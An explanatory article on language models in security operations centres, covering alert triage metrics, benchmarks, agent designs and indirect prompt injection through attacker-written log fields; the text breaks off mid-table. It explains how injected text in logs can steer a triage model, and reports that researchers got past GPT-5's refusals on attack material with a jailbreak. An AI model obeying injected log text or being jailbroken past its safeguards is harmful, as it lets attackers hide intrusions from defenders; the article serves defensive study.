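# Language models in security operations: alert triage, threat modelling, policy recommendations and manipulated inputs

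## What security teams do, and where language models entered

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to those it finds. It uses telemetry, the records that computers, networks and applications produce about their own activity, such as logins, web requests and program starts. Since about 2023, these teams have also used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to read such records and advise on them. The models help to decide which alerts deserve attention, list ways an attacker could harm a system, and propose security rules. Much of the text they process comes from outside the organisation, including some from attackers, who have an interest in influencing the model's output.

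### The path of one alert

Suppose a stranger runs a program that requests thousands of guessed page addresses from a company's web server, hoping to find an administration page that someone forgot to lock. Most of the pages don't exist, so the server returns an error for each bad request and writes a line in its log. Those lines go to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores telemetry, raises alerts and lets analysts search. One of the SIEM's detection rules matches these errors and produces an alert, a notice that gives the rule, the time, the machine and the log line that triggered it. At this point the team knows only that some recorded activity fits a pattern, not whether it is an attack.

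The alert then waits in a queue for an analyst. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, make the first decision on each alert, which is called triage. Tier 2 investigates in depth the alerts that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 handles major incidents and proactively looks for threats. For the web server alert, a tier 1 analyst would search the SIEM to find out whether the requests came from the company's own vulnerability scanner, whether any of them succeeded, and whether the same source has appeared elsewhere on the network. The analyst then either closes the alert or escalates it to tier 2. If tier 2 confirms an attack, the team contains the intruder, removes anything the intruder left behind and restores the affected systems.

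Security teams rightly dismiss most alerts. They tune detection rules for broad coverage, so the rules also match a lot of ordinary work. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call these matches benign triggers, meaning that the rule correctly found its pattern but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. They replayed four days of recorded telemetry, which included a multi-stage attack, through a SIEM and drew a sample of 1,247 alerts. Of those, 1,022 were benign, including 433 from a single rule that matches successful logins to a mail server and 25 from an antivirus program updating its database. Another rule, which matches the opening of an encrypted connection, produced 276 alerts, and an analyst could not tell from the rule's name which three came from the attack. Attacks account for a far larger share of this sample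 than of a working queue. According to Tsegai and colleagues, analysts at operational scale process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed compromises.

A wrong escalation wastes analysts' time, but the loss is known and limited. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), which reports a survey of 250 security staff for Prophet Security, a company that sells AI triage, puts a thorough investigation at about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. A wrongly dismissed alert may get no further review, so the attack continues unwatched. The report cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to other machines, an interval known as "breakout time".

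Escalating every alert, however, is not a solution. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes. Teams without enough analysts leave alerts unopened, and when the attack is real, an unopened alert does the same harm as a wrong dismissal. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts.

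### Measuring triage

The share of decisions that a tool gets right is a poor guide to its usefulness, because one of the two mistakes does much more harm than the other. On a hypothetical day, a security team receives 1,000 alerts, of which 20 come from real attacks.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 84 | 896 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

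Precision is the share of alerts escalated to analysts that came from real attacks, here 16 of 100, or 16%. Recall is the share of alerts from real attacks that the tool escalated, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of those alerts that the tool dismissed, the remaining 4 of 20, or 20%. Investigation load is the share of all alerts that the tool escalated, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is about 0.27 here, and a perfect tool would score 1.

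The tool in the table classified 912 alerts correctly, an accuracy of 91.2%. A tool that dismissed every alert would have been right 980 times, so a tool can reach 98% accuracy without catching any attacks. The reliability of dismissals can mislead in the same way. Of the tool's 900 dismissals, 896 were correct, which is better than 99%, but it still missed one attack alert in five. Both figures look excellent whenever attacks are rare, so they mean little without the false-negative rate.

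Investigation load also needs to be read alongside the false-negative rate. If the tool became stricter and escalated only 50 alerts, 10 of them real, its load would halve to 5%, but its false-negative rate would rise from 20% to 50%. A buyer who saw only the lower load would think the tool had improved. But wrong escalations also take time to investigate, and at Kohgadai's average of 75 minutes each, the 84 in the table would take 105 hours. Whether catching 16 attack alerts justifies that time depends on what the attacks would have done, which no metric measures.

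### What the models do, and how much a team lets them do

SOCs had automation long before language models. Older tools score unusual log entries, group related events or trace chains of cause and effect between programs and files. Tsegai and colleagues point out that these tools all follow a procedure fixed in advance and cannot choose what to look up next when the evidence is too thin. A language model can make that choice if it has access to search tools, and it can write its reasons in ordinary language for an analyst to check. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) names Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench among the systems that apply language models to SIEM and cloud telemetry.

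In triage, a language model may only comment on an alert that an analyst pastes in, while a triage agent also queries security tools before it gives a decision. Threat modelling is separate from alert triage and typically takes place when engineers design or change a system. They often use a checklist such as STRIDE to draw up a threat model, which is a structured list of the ways to attack the system, the harm each attack would do and the measures that would prevent it. A policy recommendation is a proposed security rule that sets who may open a file store, which connections a firewall lets through, what pattern raises an alert or which alerts the team no longer sees.

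These jobs affect one another. A threat model suggests what to detect, a detection rule produces alerts, and an analyst who has dismissed the same harmless alert a hundred times asks for an exception. A wrong exception has longer-lasting effects than a wrong dismissal because it suppresses every later alert that matches it, including any that an attacker triggers, instead of just one.

The damage a model's mistake can do also depends on how much the team lets the model do unaided. At the lowest level, the model summarises and a person decides. At the next, it recommends a verdict or an action, which a person approves and carries out. Above that, it closes alerts without review. At the top, it disables accounts, cuts machines off from the network or changes rules. In Kohgadai's survey, which gives a rough picture of current practice, 44% of respondents let AI recommend actions that a human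 then executes, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, 13% extend that to medium-risk actions and 13% keep it to read-only triage. None reported full autonomy. The survey also found that 57% require a human to review every verdict before an alert is closed, which suggests that many teams already let some alerts close without review.

Read-only access prevents many kinds of accidents, but an agent with that access can still wrongly report that an attack is harmless. Vendors tend to present read-only access as the cautious choice. In ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, another seller of AI for SOCs, describes an agent that collects evidence and has no privileges to change anything.

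### Text that the attacker wrote

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the data under examination as one run of text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an application will later fetch it, and the model treats that text as an instruction instead of as data. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) named the attack to distinguish it from cases where users type manipulative prompts into their own chatbot. In an indirect attack, the user is a bystander or the victim. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the problem to applications that combine trusted instructions with third-party data without a reliable way to keep them separate.

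SQL injection, an older attack, looks similar to prompt injection. A visitor types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing commands and data to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against expecting an equivalent fix for prompt injection. Developers can train models to prioritise instructions, or mark which part of the input is data, but these measures add a distinction that models do not inherently make. The NCSC recommends thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a helper with legitimate powers that an outsider can manipulate it into using for the outsider's benefit.

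Security data is unusually exposed to this. An assistant that browses the web will occasionally encounter a hostile page, whereas a SOC tool's main job is to read about hostile activity. *Poisoning the Watchtower* describes security logs as "records of adversarial interaction." In the web server example, the log lines contain the page addresses that the stranger requested, and the stranger could put words in those addresses. Once such a field enters the prompt, the attacker controls part of the prompt. The attacker does not need to break in, because failed requests are logged too. The tool cannot protect itself by discarding suspicious text, because that text is the evidence it has to analyse.

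Injected instructions are one kind of manipulated input, which is any data that an attacker has written or arranged so that the tool reaches a wrong conclusion. An intruder can also manipulate the input without giving the model any instructions, for example by giving a malicious program the name of a common system utility, which works on people too.

### Who uses these tools in 2026

Most figures on adoption come from vendors. The SANS Institute, a security training company, is the closest to a disinterested source. Its *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations. Of these, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% use them as part of a defined workflow, while 43% use them without one. "AI or machine learning" also covers older statistical methods, so 79% is best read as an upper limit for language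 models. A vendor, Horizon3.ai, sponsored the survey, and SANS also has a commercial interest in the findings. Crowley's main worry is that some analysts cannot challenge what an AI tool tells them, and SANS sells courses that teach this skill.

Adoption rates in vendor surveys range from about 40% to 95%, largely because their questions differ. Kohgadai found that 40% of respondents were running AI in the SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Dropzone's survey, according to ITPro, found 39% with AI in full production. Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, surveyed 1,450 security professionals. Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn* reports that 95% of them used AI agents or assistants to some degree, but that AI carried only 17% of the workload on average.

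The surveys disagree just as widely about how many alerts go uninvestigated, which is the problem the tools are meant to solve. Prophet Security's figure fell by twelve points between the survey reported in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) and the one a year later. The highest figures come from Vectra AI and from a Ponemon Institute study for Crogl, another AI vendor, announced in *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026).

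| Vendor behind the survey | Reported by | Respondents | Alerts not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 2026 | Kohgadai | 250 | 28% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | Kohgadai | nearly 300 | 40% |
| Dropzone AI | ITPro | not given | 55% |
| Crogl | Crogl | 649 | 63% |
| Vectra AI | Techzine | 1,450 | 63% |

Differences in wording probably explain part of the spread. Dropzone counted alerts that teams never "investigated or validated", while Vectra counted alerts that stayed unaddressed, and a respondent could reasonably give different answers to the two. The results also depend on who replied. In Prophet's 2026 survey the median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day and the mean was close to 1,000, so a few very large SOCs see most of the alerts, and the result will shift with how many of them are in the sample. Prophet's drop from 40% to 28% could mean that AI is clearing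 the backlog, but it could as easily mean that different people answered. A large backlog also helps every firm in the table sell its products, and Crowley's survey, the obvious check, gives no figure for uninvestigated alerts. It seems safe to believe that many teams leave a substantial share of their alerts unopened, but any more exact estimate would be a guess.

Fewer security teams report good value from AI than have adopted it. In the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, a survey of roughly 200 SOCs, about 10% said that AI had delivered excellent value, about 19% good value, and the remaining 71% some value or none, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) associated with the vendor Conifers. Even the teams that reported excellent value may not know how well their tools perform, since a team rarely learns of the attacks that its tool has dismissed.

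## How a language model triages an alert

A language model receives an alert as a short record, like the one in the web server example. Nobody could decide that case from the record alone, because the company's own vulnerability scanner would leave the same log line. The model's performance depends largely on what else it reads before it answers.

### From record to verdict

The model reaches the SIEM and other systems only through tools that its developers provide, such as a log search, a staff directory and a service that looks up known malicious addresses. It writes a request for a tool in an agreed format, and an ordinary program runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. For the web server alert, a sensible first query would count the stranger's page requests over the past hour and group them by outcome. If the SIEM returns 4,000 errors and two successes,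 the model can look up which two pages the server delivered, and then check whether the address belongs to the company's scanner.

If the two pages were the home page and a logo, the alert can probably be closed. If one was an unlocked administration page and a login followed from the same address, the alert needs an analyst at once. The evidence needed to decide is usually spread across separate systems. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists intrusion detection alerts, network traffic records and authentication events among the sources an investigator has to combine.

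The model finishes with a verdict, its reasons, the addresses and accounts involved, and suggested next steps, often in a fixed format that other software can read. Many tools also require a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model writes this score the same way it writes the rest of its answer, so a team that wants to close every alert the model calls benign with a confidence above 0.9 must first check how often those verdicts are right.

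A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so all the logs for an alert may not fit. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, worked with network recordings that often ran to several gigabytes, and used a separate step to summarise each tool's output. Without that step, GPT-4o exceeded its context window in 11 of 25 investigations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. GPT-5, which has a much larger window, never did, but it still answered more questions about network traffic with the summaries (88%) than without them (82%). The risk of using summaries is that the model cannot consider anything they leave out when it reaches a verdict.

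### Who decides what to look up

A model given a single prompt must answer from the alert and perhaps some fixed background. In a fixed workflow, developers write the queries and set the order of the steps in advance, and the model chooses among the queries and interprets the results. A free-ranging agent writes its own commands, reads the output and decides what to do next until it reaches an answer or runs out of turns. A team of agents divides the work among several prompts, each with its own role and tools.

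A fixed workflow is easier to check because its developers know every query it can run, but unlike an agent, it can't pursue a lead that they didn't foresee. Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which the model writes down its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and reasons again. In one example from Jajodia and colleagues, the agent suspects a port scan, which is a search for open services on a machine. It runs a program that lists connections and finds one address trying many ports on another. Because an agent chooses its own steps, it can also repeat a useless command or settle on the first plausible explanation.

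Newer models need less of this scaffolding. Jajodia and colleagues tested models on memory forensics, the analysis of a machine's captured memory. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 70% to 47%. GPT-5's score barely changed, because that model reasons without being told to.

### What a workflow adds to a single prompt

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), researchers at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared a single prompt with a workflow in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. They took two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server in a public research dataset. In one, an attacker probed the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in. The other came from a period when, according to the dataset's labels, nobody was attacking. The researchers then invented an alert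 from an imaginary anomaly detector and used it for both sets. It contained no more detail than "Suspicious behaviour", so it did not indicate which set included the attack.

Their workflow opens with a query that counts the events recorded by Suricata, a network intrusion detection program, and lists the most frequent signatures and addresses. The model reads this overview and chooses up to four prepared queries. It may add one query of its own, and it must provide keywords for searching the server's login and system logs. A program checks each request and runs only queries that read data from the half-hour in question. The same model then summarises the results in a separate call. A third call receives only that summary and returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests another round, up to a maximum of two. For the single-prompt comparison, the researchers sent the alert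 and the overview straight to the verdict step.

The researchers tested four small, cheap models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each ran 100 times on each set of logs, with and without the workflow. With a single prompt, no model classified the attack as malicious in any run. With the workflow, the models did so in about 93% of runs on average, from 81% for Gemma to 100% for GPT-5-mini.

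The single prompt's 0% includes "uncertain" verdicts as well as "benign" ones, because the study's accuracy measure counts both as errors on malicious cases. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models called these cases benign, but in their table of verdicts only Gemma did so every time. GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku almost always answered "uncertain". In a SOC, an uncertain alert would normally go to an analyst, so it isn't a missed attack. The table below therefore counts both "malicious" and "uncertain" verdicts as escalations.

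| Model | Attack dismissed, single prompt | Attack dismissed, workflow | False alert escalated, single prompt | False alert escalated, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 0% | 86% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 4% | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 3% | 37% | 15% |

The workflow helped the models in different ways. Claude 3 Haiku had rarely dismissed the attack even without it, but now made far fewer needless escalations. Gemma stopped dismissing every alert, but sent about half of the false ones to an analyst. Qwen dismissed the attack less often and also escalated fewer false alerts. GPT-5-mini still sent every alert to a person, but with the workflow it labelled every attack run malicious and every quiet run uncertain. A team could use those labels to decide which alerts to open first, though not to close any. GPT-5-mini labelled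 the quiet runs uncertain even though it had requested a second round of queries in 98 of the 100.

Eilertsen and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that an uncertain verdict does less harm than a wrong one. They told the models to use "malicious" and "benign" only when highly confident. Only 2 of the 400 workflow runs on the quiet logs ended in "malicious", but 172 ended in "uncertain". Most alerts in a real queue are benign, so a tool that behaved like this would still leave analysts with over 40% of them to review.

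Much of the improvement probably comes from evidence that the single prompt didn't include. In a sample output, the main reason for the malicious verdict is 286 failed logins to one user's account, recorded in login logs that only the workflow searches. The workflow's instructions also told the model to look for repeated login failures and suggested "failure" as a keyword, so the model hardly had to work out where to look. Because every run used the same two half-hours, the 93% measures how consistently the models recognised one attack, not how often they would detect attacks in general. Eilertsen and colleagues call their system a proof of concept and acknowledge that it covers one attack scenario.

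### A team of agents, and cheaper alternatives

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents for triage and uses more varied data, several thousand investigations recorded in companies' working SOCs. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security vendor. One of the agents manages the process, and another assigns the alert to one or more of seven workflows, such as unusual file access or logins from places too far apart. Each workflow's agent queries the company's systems and applies written criteria. For distant logins, it checks whether the locations are more than 500 miles apart and the time between logins is too short for the journey. A final agent combines the findings into a report and escalates the alert if any workflow called for it.

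Wei and colleagues compared this team with a single prompt and with a single ReAct agent that had the same tools.

| Set-up | F1 on alerts that need action | Reported false-positive rate | Tokens per alert | Tool calls per alert | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.61 | 29.8% | 2,100 | 0 | 28 s |
| Single agent with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 4,152 | 1.3 | 45 s |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 23,600 | 3.1 | 152 s |

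Tools alone raised the F1 score by only 0.05, perhaps because the single agent rarely used them. CORTEX's team of agents added another 0.12. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from dividing the work, because Wei and colleagues describe the calibrated criteria only for CORTEX, and a single agent with the same criteria might have closed part of the gap.

The results tables do not include the false-negative rate, the figure that matters most to a SOC. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.78 would mean that CORTEX missed 22% of the alerts that needed action. The false-positive rate is ambiguous. Wei and colleagues define it as the errors among alerts that the system called non-actionable, which would ordinarily be missed attacks, but they discuss it as a measure of false alarms.

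The team also costs more to run. Suppliers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. At 10,000 alerts a day, CORTEX would process 236 million tokens and need about 18 investigations running in parallel around the clock. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such costs by training small models, each for one category of threat, to justify a verdict in three to five bullet points. A large model in the cloud only chooses which small model should handle the alert, and the detailed analysis stays on the company's own machines. They report 94.2% accuracy in grading risk and 40.6% less delay than with long written reasoning, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of missed attacks. Other designs settle some alerts before calling a language model.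 The system in a thesis by Zane resolved 15% of cases this way, in a tenth of a second.

For alerts with a regular structure, an older technique may work as well as a language model. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, tested eight general-purpose language models and several conventional classifiers on 178 labelled alerts. A linear support vector machine, a simple statistical method that learns a dividing line from labelled examples, had the highest F1 score for separating true from false alerts. Several language models caught most of the true alerts but did badly at ranking alerts from low to critical. Those that found the serious cases also gave high priority to many less serious ones. The test set was small, so the methods could rank differently on another. A conventional classifier also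 needs labelled data and regular retraining, and it doesn't write an explanation that an analyst can check. Still, a team that wants only a true-or-false label has reason to try one before paying for an agent.

### Reading evidence and finding it

Several benchmarks test the skills that triage needs, and scores depend heavily on how much of the evidence the test supplies. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) supplies all of it. One set of questions gives the model a report from a sandbox, an isolated machine in which analysts run a suspicious program and record what it does. The other set uses published reports on attackers, which the model sees as page images. Both sets are multiple-choice, and more than one option can be correct. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) skips the sandbox questions because the reports are long, with full prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. It describes two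 ways of scoring the answers. Exact match requires every correct option and no wrong one. The Jaccard score gives partial credit by dividing the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that are either chosen or correct. If A and C are correct and the model answers A and B, the exact-match score is 0 and the Jaccard score is one third.

Jajodia and colleagues' benchmark, SIABench, gives an agent the right file and has it find the answer inside. Its 25 incident scenarios come from websites that train junior analysts and contain 229 questions about network recordings, memory captures, malicious files, phishing emails and logs. The researchers reworded the questions to remove hints. For instance, instead of asking which address was responsible for a port scan, they ask whether there was a scan and, if so, who carried it out.

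A separate triage test contains 135 alerts from two public network datasets, TII-SSRC-23 and CIC-IDS2017. To produce the alerts, the researchers cut the recorded traffic into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran two intrusion detection programs on them. They gave the agent one alert at a time, with the matching piece of traffic, and asked whether the alert was a true or a false positive. They tested 11 models on the scenarios and four on the alerts.

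| Model | Scenarios fully solved (of 25) | Average share of questions solved | Real attack alerts recognised (of 55) | False alerts recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8 | 81.7% | 54 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 80.7% | 52 | 80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 71.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 57.9% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 | 49.3% | 51 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 41.6% | – | – |
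| o3-mini | 1 | 41.1% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 32.5% | 47 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 23.3% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 16.5% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 7.0% | – | – |

The best models answered about four in five questions but completed fewer than a third of the scenarios. One reason is that later questions can depend on earlier steps, so an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic will also fail every later question about that PDF. Weaker models got stuck repeating commands, gave up after a few attempts or chose the most obvious suspect, such as the address with the most traffic. GPT-5 returned policy-violation errors on some of the attack material, and Jajodia and colleagues could run it through all the scenarios only with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model disregard its safety rules.

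The triage scores look much better, and GPT-5 has the highest overall accuracy, at 98%. But it missed three of the 55 real attacks, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed one and wrongly escalated seven false alerts. A SOC that worries more about missed attacks than extra work might therefore prefer Claude, though a difference of two missed attacks is too small to settle the choice. GPT-5 escalated none of the 80 false alerts, but with so few cases, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.7%, or 370 needless escalations for every 10,000 benign alerts.

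These scores mostly measure how well a model reads evidence. The agent is given the traffic for each alert, already cut to a manageable size, so it doesn't have to decide which of a company's many log sources to search or how far back to go. Attacks also make up 41% of the alerts, far more than in a real alert queue.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to find the evidence itself. The researchers staged eight attacks, modelled on real ones, against a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud and stored the telemetry in a database of 57 tables. They drew a graph linking each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses involved in it. Each of the 589 test questions gives the agent one alert and asks for a detail connected to another, so the agent has to query the database and follow the links between the two alerts.

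A correct answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains details from earlier steps on the path. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, the step before that 0.16, and each earlier step 0.4 times the one after it. An agent that gets the two steps before the answer but not the answer itself scores 0.56. The average reward can therefore be higher than the share of questions solved, but never lower.

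Wu and colleagues report the highest average score for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.487. GPT-4o scored 0.293. Opus 4.5 scored lowest on the two longest attacks, with 0.491 on an intrusion of nearly eight hours and 0.514 on a phishing campaign of more than five days. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Scores on the benchmark also depend on how a model is used. Microsoft (2025), whose researchers helped build the benchmark, reported an average of 56.2% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and a drop of nearly 19% at lower settings. Security Risk Advisors' *Examining the ExCYTIn-Bench Approach for Benchmarking AI Incident Response Capabilities* reports that GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.563 when researchers combined several methods around the same model.

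Even ExCyTIn-Bench is easier than live triage in one respect, because each question specifies what to find and the data always contains an attack. An agent triaging a live alert doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may stop searching as soon as it has a harmless explanation.

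## Why triage agents close alerts that were real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark to measure how often agents dismiss real attacks. It mixes attack alerts with benign ones, and the agent must do its own searching. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in five common set-ups, and every one dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

### A test that starts from a bare alert

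The telemetry comes from AIT-LDSv2, a public dataset whose creators simulated a small company's network and an attack on it, and marked the log entries that the attack caused. Tsegai and colleagues replayed these logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, to produce their 1,247 alerts. They used the marks to label 225 alerts as attacks and the rest as benign, and hid the labels from the agents. SIABench supplies the network traffic for each alert, but in this study the agents receive only the alert and must query the SIEM for everything else. They can list other alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes or rare combinations.

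All five set-ups used the same model, alerts and search tools. The table's counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from rates that Tsegai and colleagues report.

| Set-up | How the model works | Tool calls allowed | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and answers in one pass | 3 | 91 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 116 | 51.6% |
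| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 15 | 122 | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own work and revises | 7 | 115 | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, and revises | 10 | 158 | 70.2% |

Direct-Prompt used the fewest tokens, about 5,100 per alert, and missed the fewest attack alerts. CoVe used 33,400 tokens per alert and missed 67 more of them. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five set-ups, so few of the misses were unavoidable. Some of the variation between set-ups is probably luck, because each one handled each alert only once. But only three attack alerts had a log line that also appeared in benign activity, ignoring timestamps and process numbers, so most of the failures came from how the agents searched and how they treated what they found.

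### Empty searches

ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts (69 of 70) when its searches returned no records, but 30.3% (47 of 155) when at least one search returned something. Direct-Prompt had a smaller gap, 80.0% against 27.6%. The other three set-ups each dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches found nothing.

In the web server example, a search can come back empty in the middle of an attack. A scanning program requests each guessed URL once, so an agent that searches for the exact URL in the alert will find no other requests, even though the scanner requested thousands of other pages in that hour. A search for the scanner's IP address would find them all. An empty result rules out only what the agent searched for, but the agents often treated it as a sign that nothing else had happened. None of the five set-ups included a step to check whether the search was wide enough.

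Searching longer did not correct the error. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its queries came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. An attacker who leaves few searchable traces benefits from this pattern without having to influence the model.

Dismissing an alert when an investigation finds no records looks reasonable if one counts only correct answers. Across the five set-ups, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal, and 937 of those dismissals were correct. In a real queue, where attacks are much rarer, nearly all such dismissals would be correct.

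Only 211 of the 602 dismissals of attack alerts across the five set-ups followed investigations that found nothing. In the other 391, the agent had retrieved at least some records and still reached the wrong verdict. It is also unclear how far the empty searches caused the dismissals, because an alert with little related activity may be harder both to search for and to judge. Tsegai and colleagues used benign alerts as a control, and the dismissal rate for those alerts changed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether the agent found records. This is a weak control because the agents dismissed the great majority of benign alerts anyway, which left the rate little room to rise. A better test would rerun the same attack alerts with the search results removed.

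### Review without new evidence

Self-Refine and CoVe both make the model check its work before the verdict becomes final, and in both cases the check made the verdicts less accurate overall. Self-Refine's check changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe's check changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong.

About nine in ten of the first verdicts were right, so a review had many more correct verdicts to spoil than wrong ones to repair. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts and repaired 16. Changing 95 at random would have repaired about nine, so the review was only slightly better than chance at picking out the wrong verdicts. In 74 of the 95 cases, the model retrieved no new records before changing its verdict. It reread the same evidence, with its earlier reasoning still in the prompt, and interpreted it differently.

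Self-review also harmed the two methods in different ways. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, so its wrong escalations rose from 8 to 65, while its missed attack alerts rose only from 109 to 115. CoVe reversed 79 escalations, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. Self-review is therefore a major reason that CoVe missed attacks, but in Self-Refine it mainly created more work for analysts.

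Tsegai and colleagues also found that the agents searched no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a wrong dismissal does more harm and so warrants a harder search. In every set-up, the average number of tool calls before a dismissal was within about 25% of the number before an escalation. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Part of this difference may come from the kinds of alerts involved, since most dismissals concerned routine events such as mail logins, which may have had fewer related records to find. But no set-up required stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it.

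### AIDA's four roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these three faults. It divides triage among four roles that share a record of the investigation. They can add entries to the record but can't change old ones. In one of the paper's examples, the alert reports a successful but harmless login to an employee's mailbox from an address inside the company.

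The Strategist, a language model, chooses what to look up. It sends each request to the Executor, an ordinary program that runs the search and records whether it returned results, found nothing or failed. After at most five tool calls, the Strategist must give a verdict and cite the records that support it. In the mail example, it found seven logins to the same account within three minutes, inferred that a script was using the account, and classified the alert as an attack with a confidence of 0.95.

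The Adversary then checks the verdict. It sees the alert, the verdict and the retrieved records, but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that reasoning doesn't influence the check. It can object that the records contradict the verdict or that a specific piece of evidence is missing. Here it pointed out that the record contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the company. Seven successful logins were also consistent with a mail program reconnecting.

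The Judge reads both sides and either decides or orders another round of searching, up to three rounds. It may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert. In this case, the Strategist had retrieved the account's login history for the surrounding period. The history showed nothing suspicious, and the Judge dismissed the alert.

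On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 3.1%, and escalated 12 benign ones. Its investigation load was 18.4%, just above the 18.0% a perfect tool would have had on this sample. AIDA made an average of 4.8 tool calls before closing an alert, compared with 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about $0.11, so a team with 10,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $1,100 a day.

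### Where the improvement came from

In the mail example, the Adversary and the Judge prevented a needless escalation. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of which would have escalated a benign alert. It never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of an attack alert, and it never ordered a second round of searching. AIDA's much lower false-negative rate must therefore come from the Strategist's investigations, perhaps helped by the way the Executor presents the results.

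Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with some of its roles removed, on 300 alerts, 54 of which came from the attack. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Roles in use | Attack alerts missed | Benign alerts escalated | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
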